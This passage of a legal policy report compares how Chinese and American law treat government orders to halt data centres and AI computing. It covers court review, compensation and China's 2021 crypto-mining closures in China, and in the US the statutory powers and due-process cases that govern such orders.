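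A judge who reviews a CAC order is in an especially weak position, because cancelling it would mean contradicting people who rank above the court. The CAC reports to a Party group that Xi Jinping leads, and Article 3 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, requires cybersecurity work to uphold Party leadership. Similarly, Duan, Cai and Hu note that the Data Security Law puts major data-security matters under the Central National Security Commission, another Party body.

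Local governments can also influence judges, because they have traditionally paid for the courts in their area and the local people's congress appoints the judges. A county that shuts down a data centre may therefore control the budget and careers of those who review the shutdown. The State Council's General Office (2016) acknowledged in an opinion to all provinces and ministries that government bodies still interfered in administrative cases and failed to carry out judgments properly. It told them not to use coordination meetings, documents or oral requests to press courts to reject valid cases or to spare an agency that should lose. It also told them not to use economic development or social stability as an excuse, which suggests that officials had been doing so.

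China has tried to weaken this local influence over courts in two ways. In 2014, provinces began taking over court budgets and appointments from cities and counties. The litigation law also moves some cases away from the local court. Suits against a county government or a central ministry start in an intermediate court, one level above the basic courts. Article 18 lets a province's high court, with the Supreme People's Court's approval, choose courts to hear administrative cases from several districts. Many provinces chose the former railway courts, which did not depend on county governments.

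These reforms help an operator if the pressure comes from the county, but do little if it comes from the provincial Party committee or Beijing, which is more likely when a halt concerns national security. In such a case, a county that collects taxes from the data centre might even prefer to keep it open, but the operator must normally sue in a court where the agency that gave the order is based.

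### How plaintiffs have fared

*An Alternate Vision* reports that plaintiffs in Chinese administrative cases win relief about a quarter of the time. The figure comes from a 2018 article by the legal scholar He Haibo and covers administrative litigation generally, including disputes over land, fines, detention and permits. So it is only a rough guide to an operator's chances against a halt order.

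Withdrawals make any success rate harder to interpret. A plaintiff may withdraw because the agency has changed its decision and given it what it wanted, or because officials have threatened it. The law requires the court to approve each withdrawal and lets it fine or detain anyone who uses deception or intimidation to obtain one. A cloud company could easily withdraw both because the regulator has let its service reopen and because it doesn't want to annoy the people who will renew its licence.

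The article also looks more closely at computing companies, using about 200 judgments that mention the Cybersecurity Law, downloaded from the official court database in September 2020. About 29 were administrative cases. In six of these, the court cited the law in its ruling, and the plaintiffs lost all six. If each plaintiff had the normal one-in-four chance of winning, all six would lose about 18 percent of the time, so the result alone does not show that courts treat cybersecurity cases differently.

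The article describes two cases involving online businesses. In 2018, a Shanghai court upheld a police penalty against Shanghai Xincheng Telecom, which had connected customers to the network without checking their real names. The court also confirmed that the police could carry out security inspections. In 2019, the alleged operator of an online forum in Hunan challenged a police warning for keeping only four months of network logs when the law required six. He argued that another person was the registered owner and submitted screenshots showing six months of logs. A railway court heard the case instead of the ordinary local court, but he still lost. The court rejected both arguments summarily.

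Neither case appears to have involved a shutdown, and the defendants in both were police bureaus, not the CAC or China's industry ministry. The courts accepted the authorities' evidence in relatively minor disputes, where the police had little to lose. A company fighting the closure of a whole data centre would have much more to gain, but the agency would also have more to lose.

The database supports only limited conclusions because courts may withhold judgments, and several cases in the article have since disappeared from the site. Courts might be especially unlikely to publish a judgment for an operator that challenged a politically sensitive halt. If a company never sues, there is no judgment to publish. Didi, a ride-hailing company that officials fined after a cybersecurity review, publicly accepted its penalty.

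### Why free speech gives an operator no claim

A company that officials close because of what its chatbot says would have difficulty relying on Article 35 of the Chinese Constitution, because the article guarantees freedom of speech to citizens, and a company is not a citizen. An individual user would also have trouble, because Article 63 of the litigation law requires courts to decide administrative cases on the basis of laws, administrative regulations and local regulations, and does not mention the Constitution.

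China's Constitution gives the legislature's standing committee, not the courts, the power to interpret it. The Supreme People's Court moved towards applying the Constitution directly in 2001, when it relied on the constitutional right to education in a case about a woman whose identity another student had stolen to attend school. It withdrew that ruling in 2008. Since then, Chinese courts have had no established way to cancel a halt order for violating a constitutional right.

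The Cybersecurity Law contains a right that courts can apply, but the right is narrow. It protects the use of networks "in accordance with the law", so other legal restrictions on content also limit it. *An Alternate Vision* describes a man in Guizhou who spent ten days in detention for posting a video of someone injured during a government demolition. Police said the video was fake and damaged the local government's reputation. He argued on appeal that the Cybersecurity Law protected his right to expose corrupt behaviour. The court did not address this argument and told internet users to be careful when posting about the Party, the government or mass incidents. The court sided with the authorities in all four of the article's cases on politically sensitive speech.

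An AI company can therefore argue that its model did not produce the banned answer, that officials used the wrong procedure, or that closing the service was excessive, but it cannot expect a court to rule the ban on the answer unconstitutional.

### Ordinary disputes and political ones

Scholars disagree about how much administrative litigation achieves. The title of an early article by Susan Finder (1989) compared suing the Chinese state to throwing an egg against a stone. A success rate of one in four suggests that this is too pessimistic for everyday disputes. Some plaintiffs also get an agency to change its decision before judgment. A court that is not independent can still be useful to a company contesting a fine or a refused permit, because the Party has little reason to care who wins and some reason to want local officials to obey the law.

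*An Alternate Vision* finds that Chinese courts protect people's economic interests online but support state control of political speech. Of the roughly 32 civil cases in which the court relied on the Cybersecurity Law, plaintiffs won 19, often against large internet companies. The same courts never upheld a plaintiff's internet rights against the authorities when the case involved politically controversial speech.

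If a provincial telecom authority suspends a small hosting company for working outside its licence, the dispute is an ordinary one, and a court might well cancel the order if the authority skipped the hearing. An order to stop a leading AI model on national security grounds is much more likely to interest senior Party officials, and a judge would need unusual courage to suspend it. The company might also choose not to sue. If it runs twenty data centres under licences from the same ministry, it might prefer to lose one rather than put the others at risk.

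## Does China compensate the owners of computing equipment it shuts down?

A Chinese operator that proves a shutdown was unlawful can recover the costs it had to keep paying while the machines were off, but not the profit it would have made. If the shutdown was lawful, the operator may get nothing unless officials withdrew its licence, took over its equipment for their own use or broke an official promise. The largest test of these rules so far came in 2021, when China closed its cryptocurrency mines. At least one owner learned that it would lose power only on the day of the cutoff, and it is unclear whether the government ever compensated anyone.

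### Unlawful halts

The *State Compensation Law of the People's Republic of China*, available in Chinese from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), entitles a company to payment if officials unlawfully suspend its business or revoke its licence. It also covers unlawful seizures and any other unlawful act that damages property, so an operator can claim over an emergency shutdown as well as a penalty. Foreign companies can claim too. The state does not pay for damage that claimants bring on themselves, so an operator that refused to disconnect an attacker might lose its claim even if officials had skipped the hearing.

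Article 36 limits compensation for a revoked licence or a suspended business to "necessary overhead expenses" during the suspension, as translated in Beijing Review's *Chapter IV Forms and Assessment of Compensation* (2010). The operator in the earlier 18-day example would lose $8.64 million in revenue and could recover at most its $2.7 million in continuing costs, leaving it $5.94 million worse off than without the halt. If it stayed shut for the nine and a half months that a full court case can take, it would recover about $43 million of roughly $137 million in lost revenue.

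The word "necessary" could reduce the payment further. An agency might accept the rent and the wages of the engineers who maintain the cooling system, but not the wages of the sales staff. The rule also covers only the suspension itself, so it doesn't compensate a company for customers who leave during the halt and never return. More profitable companies would recover a smaller share of their lost revenue. The operator in the example would recover less than a third, while a hosting company that barely breaks even would recover most of it.

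A separate rule covers "direct losses" from other damage to property. In 2022, the Supreme People's Court clarified that courts must value these losses at the market price when the damage occurred, according to Xinhua's *Top court updates rules on administrative compensation* (2022). If an abrupt power cut destroyed 50 chips that would have sold for $20,000 each that day, the operator could claim another $1 million.

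The operator can ask the agency for payment directly or add the claim to an application for reconsideration or a lawsuit. An agency that receives a direct claim has two months to decide. It must listen to the operator and can negotiate the amount. If it refuses, offers too little or misses the deadline, the operator has three months to sue. Each side must prove what it asserts, so the operator needs records of its costs, which may be hard to produce if officials have sealed the building. Once the operator wins a final decision and applies for the money, the agency has seven days to request the funds and the finance department has 15 days to pay. The state charges no fee for the claim and no tax on the payment.

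These rules give officials some reason to be careful. Under the State Council's rules on compensation costs, each level of government pays from its own budget, so a county that unlawfully closes a data centre cannot pass the cost to the central government. The agency must also make officials who acted deliberately or with gross negligence repay some or all of the money. An official who closes a data centre as a favour to a competitor therefore takes a personal financial risk, at least on paper. But that risk is small compared with the damage because compensation is limited, and it arises only if the operator dares to make a claim and wins.

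### Lawful halts

The State Compensation Law does not cover lawful halts, so the operator must find another law that entitles it to payment. The three most likely statutes each cover only some shutdowns.

The Administrative Licensing Law lets officials withdraw a valid licence in the public interest if the rules behind it change or circumstances change substantially, but they must compensate the holder for its property losses. An operator that loses its licence as a punishment has no such right. The law contains no formula for compensation, but the Supreme People's Court's rules on licensing cases generally limit it to actual losses where no other rule sets the amount. If officials withdrew a cloud company's telecom licence and restored it after 18 days, the company could probably claim the $2.7 million in continuing costs but would struggle to get the lost profit. If it never got the licence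 back, it could also claim for equipment that it could no longer use or sell at a reasonable price. If officials suspended the licence for 18 days instead, they could argue that they had not withdrawn it and owed nothing.

The Emergency Response Law allows governments to requisition equipment, buildings and other property in an emergency. They must return the property afterwards and pay fair and reasonable compensation. Suppose a city takes over the operator's 10,000 chips for 18 days to analyse an attack on its hospitals. The normal rental price would be a sensible measure of fair compensation, so the operator could ask for the full $8.64 million. If the city instead orders the operator to leave the chips idle for 18 days, the rule on requisition probably does not apply, because the city has not used them. The law also requires local governments to plan for relief and compensation after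 an emergency, but it does not entitle a company to any particular sum, so the operator could receive nothing.

Article 13 of the Constitution also requires compensation when the state expropriates or requisitions private property. It is of little help to an operator with idle chips, because it covers the same kinds of taking as the statutes and Chinese courts do not enforce the Constitution directly.

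The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, requires local governments to honour their contracts with private companies and the policy commitments they have lawfully made to them, even after a change of leadership. If the national or public interest requires a government to break a commitment, it must follow the proper procedure and compensate the company for its losses. An operator with a written promise of ten years' uninterrupted power could use this law to claim for an 18-day halt. The law does not specify whether "losses" include profit, so the operator would claim the full $8.64 million and the government would probably offer only the $2.7 million in costs. Operators without such a promise and state-owned cloud companies could not use this rule.

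None of these laws gives an operator a general right to payment for a lawful order to switch off its machines. An operator that has broken no rule and received no promise may be better off if the officials acted unlawfully, because it could then recover its running costs.

### How China closed its cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency miners use specialised computers to compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. China's mines were essentially large data centres, and many operated under that name. Some local governments had attracted them with tax breaks and cheap electricity.

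On 21 May 2021, a State Council committee on financial stability called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading, according to a People's Daily report summarised in CCAS's *China Cracks Down on Bitcoin*. The provinces then acted separately. Inner Mongolia's planning commission released eight draft measures for comment on 25 May, which gave operators there a chance to object. Qinghai's industry department issued a notice on 9 June to close all mines. The same day, officials in an industrial park in Xinjiang had until 2 p.m. to shut down the mines there, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021).

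On 18 June, Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau ordered local governments to close 26 companies by 20 June, according to the translation in CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown*. The State Grid, China's main electricity company, had identified the companies as potential miners. Power companies had to check their other customers and immediately cut off any mines they found. Local governments and power companies had to report their results by 25 June. The order told local governments to be "more aware of their political stance". Many miners had expected Sichuan to be more lenient because its mines ran largely on hydropower.

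The order went to local governments and power companies, not to the mine owners. It cited a provincial government meeting and the State Council committee's meeting as its basis, but no statute, and it did not mention a hearing, an appeal or compensation. State media reported a few days later that officials would close the 26 suspected sites if they confirmed mining there (Huang (2021), in *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining*). This suggests that officials intended to check the facts, but they had only two days, and the order did not require them to ask the owners.

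Mine owners therefore had about four weeks' warning that the government was turning against them, but very little notice of when they would have to stop. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reports that the city of Ya'an promised on Thursday 17 June to get rid of Bitcoin mining within a year. Miners in the city received a notice that night to switch off for inspection, and the provincial order followed the next day. When Caixin asked about copies of the order circulating online, the provincial energy bureau, which had supposedly issued it, said it was still checking whether they were genuine.

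The question was reasonable. *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining* (Barrett, 2021) explains that a few days earlier, news outlets had reported a mining ban in neighbouring Yunnan based on a notice that appeared to be fake, and had to retract the story. An owner who switched off in response to a leaked document might have lost money over a forgery, but waiting for confirmation risked missing a deadline two days away.

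On Saturday 19 June, a local branch of the State Grid, the electricity supplier of the New York-listed company BIT Mining, told the company's subsidiary in Ganzi that the power would go off at 9 p.m. that day, according to The Block's *Publicly-listed Chinese mining firm has already sent bitcoin miners to Kazakhstan*. The Ganzi data centre then stopped operating. The Block also reported that most of the sites on the list had previously received local approval.

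The national rules came later, in a notice that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, and ten other central bodies signed on 3 September and published on 24 September. The notice banned new mines but told local governments to set a suitable timetable for closing existing ones, which was more lenient than Sichuan's two days. It also added 0.30 yuan to the price of each kilowatt-hour that a mine used while it was closing. Sichuan set its own surcharge at 2 yuan, enough to roughly quadruple a typical commercial rate. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the ban on new mines would also count when the central government assessed how well local governments saved energy, which gave officials a career reason to be strict.

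The NDRC later added cryptocurrency mining to its official list of obsolete industries, but Forkast's *China officially labels crypto mining obsolete* notes that the NDRC set no deadline for eliminating it. Sichuan had already closed the listed mines by then.

### Whether mine owners could claim compensation

The losses were large for some companies. Loto Interactive, a Hong Kong-listed subsidiary of BIT Mining, had to stop two data centres in Sichuan. The two centres had brought in HK$392 million (about $50 million) in 2020, or 97 percent of Loto's revenue, according to The Block's *Sichuan's bitcoin miner shutdown could dash Hong Kong-listed firm's revenues by 97%*. Loto had opened its third Sichuan data centre only a year before the closures. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *90% of China's Bitcoin mining capacity shut down* quotes a Sichuan miner who told the Chinese newspaper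 Global Times that some miners had suffered huge losses and were scrambling to find sites abroad.

An owner could have argued that the closure was unlawful because officials ended its business without a hearing and on the authority of two meetings. If that argument had succeeded, the owner would have been entitled to its running costs. It might have had difficulty showing which agency to claim from, because the power company had cut off its electricity. Under the State Compensation Law, an agency must pay for harm done by an organisation that it entrusts with official powers, which might have solved this problem. The owner would have had to prove that the power company was acting for the government and not just ending a commercial contract. The Sichuan order would have been strong evidence of this, if the owner could obtain an authentic copy.

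The second obstacle is that the law protects only "lawful rights and interests". An agency could argue that a mine had no lawful interest in continuing. This argument was weaker in June 2021 than in September, because the national notice did not yet exist and local officials had approved many of the sites. But the owner of a mine registered as an ordinary data centre to get cheap electricity would have struggled to rebut it.

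An owner whose equipment was lawfully shut down could best have argued that the local government had broken its promise of cheap power and permission to operate. The Private Economy Promotion Law would now support such a claim, but it came four years after the mining closures. It also covers only commitments that officials had the legal power to make, so a county could argue that its promise to a miner was invalid from the start.

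### What the courts did with mining contracts

Mine owners who tried to recover their losses from suppliers or business partners also did badly. Before the crackdown, Chinese courts disagreed about mining contracts, and some enforced them on the grounds that no law prohibited the trade in mining machines. After September 2021, courts generally treated such contracts as void.

The Supreme People's Court chose one of these cases as a model for other courts in February 2023. In June 2020, a company in Beijing had agreed to host mining computers for another company and keep them running. The power failed repeatedly, and the customer sued for 5.3 million yuan (about $750,000) in lost mining income. The Beijing court dismissed the claim, ruling that the contract violated public order because mining wasted energy. It relied partly on the September 2021 notice, although the companies had signed the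 contract 15 months earlier.

In another case, a buyer in Sichuan paid 62,000 yuan for three mining machines in October 2021 and found that they did not work. The court declared the sale void and ordered the seller to refund the money and the buyer to return the machines. The company in the previous case got nothing partly because it asked for lost income, whereas this buyer asked the court to cancel the contract.

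These disputes were between private companies, so they do not settle what the state owes a mine owner, but they make a claim against the state look even less promising. A court that refuses to protect mining income from a careless business partner is unlikely to order a county to replace that income. Judges have also gone beyond deciding private disputes. After Beijing's first case on a mining contract, the court wrote to Sichuan's planning commission about the mines involved, and the authorities promptly demolished them. In November 2025, the Supreme People's Court joined the police, the central bank and the NDRC at a meeting on stopping virtual-currency speculation, according to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (2025).

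### How much mining survived

The best-known figures come from the Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, kept by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The index put China's share of the computing power devoted to Bitcoin at 46 percent in April 2021, zero in July and August, and around 20 percent between September 2021 and January 2022.

The index estimates miners' locations from their internet addresses, so miners can avoid detection by routing their traffic through another country. Many Chinese miners probably kept running over the summer while hiding their location, then became less careful in the autumn, since nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's Bitcoin mining in a few weeks. If so, the true share never fell to zero, and the closures were less complete than they first appeared.

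Most large registered mines did disappear. A 2025 column from the University of Hong Kong's business school, which argues for allowing mining again, says that formal mining had almost vanished from China by early that year. Officials could quickly close a site that was on the State Grid's list and depended on its electricity. They had much more trouble with small, hidden operations. The lack of compensation gave owners another reason to hide instead of closing, since they would receive nothing for closing and hiding risked only the loss of their machines if inspectors found them.

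### Why AI operators might do better

The Chinese government wanted to end cryptocurrency mining, which it said used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy. But it wants more AI computing, and the Cybersecurity Law now commits the state to supporting it. Even the 2021 mining notice told officials to distinguish mines from cloud computing and other data businesses that the state wished to develop. Officials who halted an AI data centre would therefore be more likely to want it to reopen, and a government that needs private investment in computing has a reason to treat investors well.

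The mining ban still affected AI data centres. In 2022, Shanghai's economic and planning commissions told every company running data centres in the city to check whether any customer was mining, stop any mining they found and sign a pledge not to take part. Companies that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their credit record. The commissions did not threaten to close entire data centres, which suggests that officials can be more selective when they value a data centre's other work.

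The owner's loss also depends on the type of equipment. Machines built for Bitcoin mining do little else, so their owners could either ship them abroad or sell them to someone who would. BIT Mining sent some of its machines to Kazakhstan within days. If officials stopped only one AI model, the operator of the chips could rent them to other customers in China, which would reduce both its loss and its claim. But if officials closed the whole data centre, the operator would lose profit and could also owe damages to hospitals, banks and other customers whose services had stopped. A mine has few such customers. Article 36 makes no clear provision for either lost profit or damages owed to customers.

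AI operators may also have better promises to rely on, because a county that attracts a data centre with a written contract for land, power and subsidies has made the kind of commitment that the Private Economy Promotion Law protects. If Beijing later orders the data centre to stop, the county may owe compensation for a decision it did not make and could not refuse. A poor county might not have the money to pay, even if the operator has a good legal claim.

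## When does American law require notice, a hearing or court review?

American officials can stop a dangerous data centre immediately and give its operator a hearing afterwards, but only if a statute authorises them to stop it. Congress has not given officials a general power to switch off computers, so they would have to rely on laws meant for sanctions, arms production and wartime telephone networks. The constitutional duty to act fairly would add perhaps a few hours to a well-founded emergency order, but working out whether one of these laws covers the data centre could take much longer.

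### Three laws that might allow a halt

The President has no general power to close a business, even in a crisis. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting weapons production. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the seizure. An operator can likewise object that a halt order was not authorised, even if the danger is real and officials have heard the operator's side.

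The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the main American sanctions law, comes closest to allowing a halt. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* then allows him to prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, or to block it during an investigation. If a Chinese company owned the chips in an American data centre, the President could ban their use. If an American company owned the chips and rented some to a Chinese customer, he could forbid the rental, but it is less clear that he could shut down the rest of the data centre. The law would be of little use if the danger came from an AI agent built in California and the data centre was owned, financed and used by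 Americans.

IEEPA requires the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance" and to report to it immediately afterwards, but not to consult the company that receives the order. That company has strong reasons to obey. Anyone who wilfully violates an order faces up to 20 years in prison. A company that complies in good faith is not liable for the consequences, so a cloud provider that cut off a hospital on the President's orders would not owe the hospital damages.

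The President cannot use IEEPA to restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "informational materials", although some controlled exports fall outside this protection. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are informational materials. In September 2020, a federal judge relied on these exceptions to block a ban on new downloads of TikTok, a video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

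The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its AI without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses the Act to make suppliers fill its orders first. The Act also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities", but presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War.

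Officials could reserve all of a data centre's chips for military work, which would end other customers' jobs while the machines kept running. An order to leave the chips idle would stretch the meaning of "allocate", although the government could argue that it was keeping the facility from an attacker. The government could not use the Act to take over the building, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

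Congress also has to keep renewing the rest of the Act, which lapsed in October and November 2025. An official who relied on it during a lapse would probably have lacked the power to give the order. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) reports that a stopgap funding law President Trump signed that month extended defence-production authorities again. A pending bill would limit when the President can use the priority and allocation powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

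The third law, section 606 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, gives the President power over communications. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a legal commentary, describes this power as sweeping and says it applies in wartime or a national emergency. Any proclaimed national emergency allows the President to close radio stations, but to close facilities for "wire communication", he must proclaim a war or a threat of war. A cyberattack by a hostile state might justify that, but an accident at an American AI company would not. A data centre that carries internet traffic might count as a wire facility, while the operator of one that only trains models could argue that it communicates with nobody. The President can also close devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as every computer does, but only if they could guide navigation from more than five miles away.

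### What the tariff decision changes

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* limits how broadly the government can interpret laws like these. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country under IEEPA's power to "regulate . . . importation". On 20 February 2026, six of the nine justices ruled that these words do not authorize the president to tax. They pointed out that the law never mentions tariffs, and that whenever Congress has let a president impose tariffs, it has named them and set limits on them.

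The ruling gives little help to an operator whose chips belong to a foreign company. The Court treated each of the nine verbs in this part of IEEPA as a separate power, and gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples. A ban on using foreign-owned chips relies on the words "prohibit" and "use", both of which are in the statute. An order under the Defense Production Act to switch off American-owned chips looks more like the tariffs, because the government would be reading a drastic power into a general word.

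Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before the government claims a power of great economic or political importance. He rejected an exception for emergency laws. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion, but a majority had already refused a similar exception in 2023, when the Court struck down President Biden's cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

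The doctrine is more likely to defeat a broad halt than a narrow one, because the more computing the government wants to stop, the more clearly Congress must have allowed it. The government predicted that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion. An order that costs one operator $480,000 a day falls far short of that, but an order to stop all large-scale AI training in the United States would come much closer.

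### Weighing the need for a hearing

Once officials have found a law to rely on, they must consider the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take property "without due process of law". The amendment protects companies as well as people. Courts decide how much procedure it requires with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which a man who had lost his disability benefits argued that officials should have given him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed:

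- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of the extra safeguard.

It decided that the man's chance to reply in writing beforehand and to have a full hearing afterwards was enough.

When the test is applied to a data centre, the result depends heavily on how quickly the damage is growing. Suppose officials want to stop the operator with 10,000 chips from the earlier example. There is a 10 percent chance that they have the wrong operator, and an hour's telephone call would reduce the chance of a mistaken halt to 2 percent. If a mistaken halt would last seven days before a hearing ended it, it would cost the operator $3.36 million, so the call saves the operator $268,800 on average. But there is a 90 percent chance that the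 suspicion is right, in which case the call allows another hour of attacks. If the attacks cause $1 million of damage an hour, the expected cost of waiting is $900,000, and officials should stop the machines before calling. At $100,000 an hour, the expected cost is $90,000, and they should call first.

The example shows why a quick hearing after the halt weakens the argument for one before it. If the later hearing took 18 days, each mistake would cost $8.64 million and the call would save $691,200 on average. Judges do not calculate like this, and nobody would know the probabilities so precisely.

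### Halting first and hearing later

Long before *Mathews*, the Supreme Court allowed the government to act first and face a hearing later. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city health officials wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The warehouse refused to hand them over and alleged that the officials then stopped all deliveries to and from the building. The Court ruled that the city could destroy bad food without a prior hearing. The owner could sue afterwards, and the officials' opinion that the food was bad would not bind the court. The government has a somewhat stronger case for acting first against computers, because a data centre can restart after a mistaken halt, while destroyed poultry cannot be restored.

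*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) offers a better model for a modern halt order. The coal-mining law in that case let inspectors stop a mine only if they found a serious danger, such as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before anyone could fix it. Officials then had five days to answer a request to suspend the order, well before the 30-day deadline for a hearing. The mine owners argued that inspectors had sometimes made mistakes. The Court replied that any regulatory programme involves some error, and that the question was whether the procedure as a whole could treat owners fairly.

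A law on computing could copy these rules, for example by letting an official stop a data centre if its machines were attacking a hospital and the operator could not isolate the cause in time. A power to stop any "unsafe AI" would be much easier to challenge, because neither the official nor a later judge would know exactly what to look for.

The hearing must also come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed the suspension without a full prior hearing but objected that the state did not guarantee a prompt one afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it. An operator facing an 18-day halt could make the same argument. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), however, the Court let a regulator take up to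 90 days to hear and decide the case of a suspended bank president. A grand jury had already indicted him, which made a baseless suspension less likely. Similarly, a regulator that halts computing based on detailed network logs might have longer to hold a hearing than one that acts on an anonymous tip.

### What the government must disclose in a security case

In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed a case in which the government had halted a project for national security reasons. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. In the summer of 2012, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop construction. In September, President Obama ordered the company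 to sell the projects. Ralls had answered the committee's questions, but the government had not told the company what evidence it was relying on.

The court ruled that the government should have told Ralls what action it planned, shown it the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. The government could keep the classified evidence secret. The law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the judges held that they could still review whether his procedure was fair. A Chinese operator has no comparable way around the finality clause in the Data Security Law.

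The government also argued that Ralls had known it might lose the projects because it had not sought approval before buying them. *Trust the Process?* (Ellison, 2021) explains that the court refused to let officials escape due process merely by announcing that they might take property later. A warning that the government may suspend data centres should not deprive their operators of a hearing either.

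Ellison argues that technology companies should receive at least the unclassified reasons, and a chance to respond, before the President uses IEEPA to end their business. TikTok complained that it had received neither before President Trump's order of August 2020. The judge who blocked the download ban did not need to decide that complaint, and President Biden later revoked the order. Ellison's argument is convincing for a ban that takes effect weeks after its announcement, because officials have time to hear the company. It is weaker for an attack in progress, which can become more dangerous by the hour, unlike a wind farm under construction.

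A company that wins a procedural challenge may still be unable to restart its computers. The court sent Ralls's case back so that the company could see the evidence and reply, and Ralls settled with the government in 2015 without building the wind farms. In 2012, an appeals court found that the Treasury had frozen an Islamic charity's assets without properly explaining why. It still upheld the charity's designation as a terrorist organisation, because it thought a proper explanation would not have changed the result.

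### How courts review the order

If a federal agency orders the halt, the operator can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The court can cancel the order if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure or acted in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way, for example by ignoring evidence that it had targeted the wrong data centre. As in China, the agency must normally defend the order on the evidence and reasons it had at the time.

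The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President's own decisions. An operator challenging a presidential order would therefore have to argue that the President violated the Constitution or exceeded his statutory powers, usually by suing the officials who carried out the order. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the Act, an exemption that became important in June 2026. An agency that suspends a federal licence must normally first give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, but it can skip both if public health or safety requires it.

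American courts sometimes leave an unlawful decision in force while the agency corrects it, if cancelling it would cause too much disruption. This resembles Article 74 of China's litigation law, although the American agency must try to justify or replace its decision.

Filing a suit does not suspend the order. To obtain a preliminary injunction under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the operator must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

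As in China, an operator may struggle to show that lost revenue is irreparable. But the federal government is immune from many claims for money, and some courts treat a loss that nobody will repay as irreparable. In 2021, the Supreme Court accepted this argument from landlords who could not evict tenants for unpaid rent during the pandemic. An American operator with little prospect of compensation may therefore find it easier to get its machines restarted. The public interest will still count against the operator if the government has good evidence of an attack.

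For immediate relief, the operator can ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours, before the government has replied. A restraining order of this kind normally lasts up to 14 days. Rozenshtein, writing about the threat to Anthropic, expects a company in this position to obey under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to seek a restraining order at once.

### Fast rulings and deference on security

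TikTok sued on 18 September 2020 and won its injunction nine days later, just before the download ban was due to start. A court that acted as quickly could end the 18-day halt in the earlier example after nine days, saving the operator $4.32 million.

However, courts often suspend an early ruling against the government during the appeal. In the steel case, a judge ruled against President Truman three weeks after the seizure, but an appeals court suspended the ruling and the government kept the mills for another month. Two lower courts ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in May 2025. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that courts put both rulings on hold, which kept the tariffs in force until the Supreme Court's decision almost nine months later. An operator that won in the first court could similarly have to shut its servers down again the next day.

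Judges are also reluctant to contradict the government about a security risk. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court removed limits on the Navy's sonar training largely because senior officers had testified that the limits would harm readiness. Under IEEPA, the government can show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the operator. The operator's lawyers might then have to argue that the data centre was harmless without knowing what the judge had read.

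Companies challenging an order to halt computing would do better to argue that the government lacked the power to give it. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's interpretation. The steel companies, the importers and TikTok all won by arguing about legal authority, without having to persuade a judge that the government had exaggerated the danger.

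### How long an emergency order would take

If investigators discovered at 9 a.m. that a foreign company's servers in Virginia were attacking American hospitals, officials might not need to declare a new national emergency, because President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015 and his successors have repeatedly renewed it. They would have to confirm the address and the foreign ownership, write down the unclassified reasons and have a lawyer check the order. They could then telephone the data centre and ask whether it could disconnect only those servers. If everyone was available, the attack could be over by early afternoon.

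Due process would take up very little of that time. Officials would need the address and the legal basis anyway, and the explanation and the telephone call might take an hour or two. If that was too long, they could probably stop the servers first and explain later the same day. The operator should then get a hearing within days.

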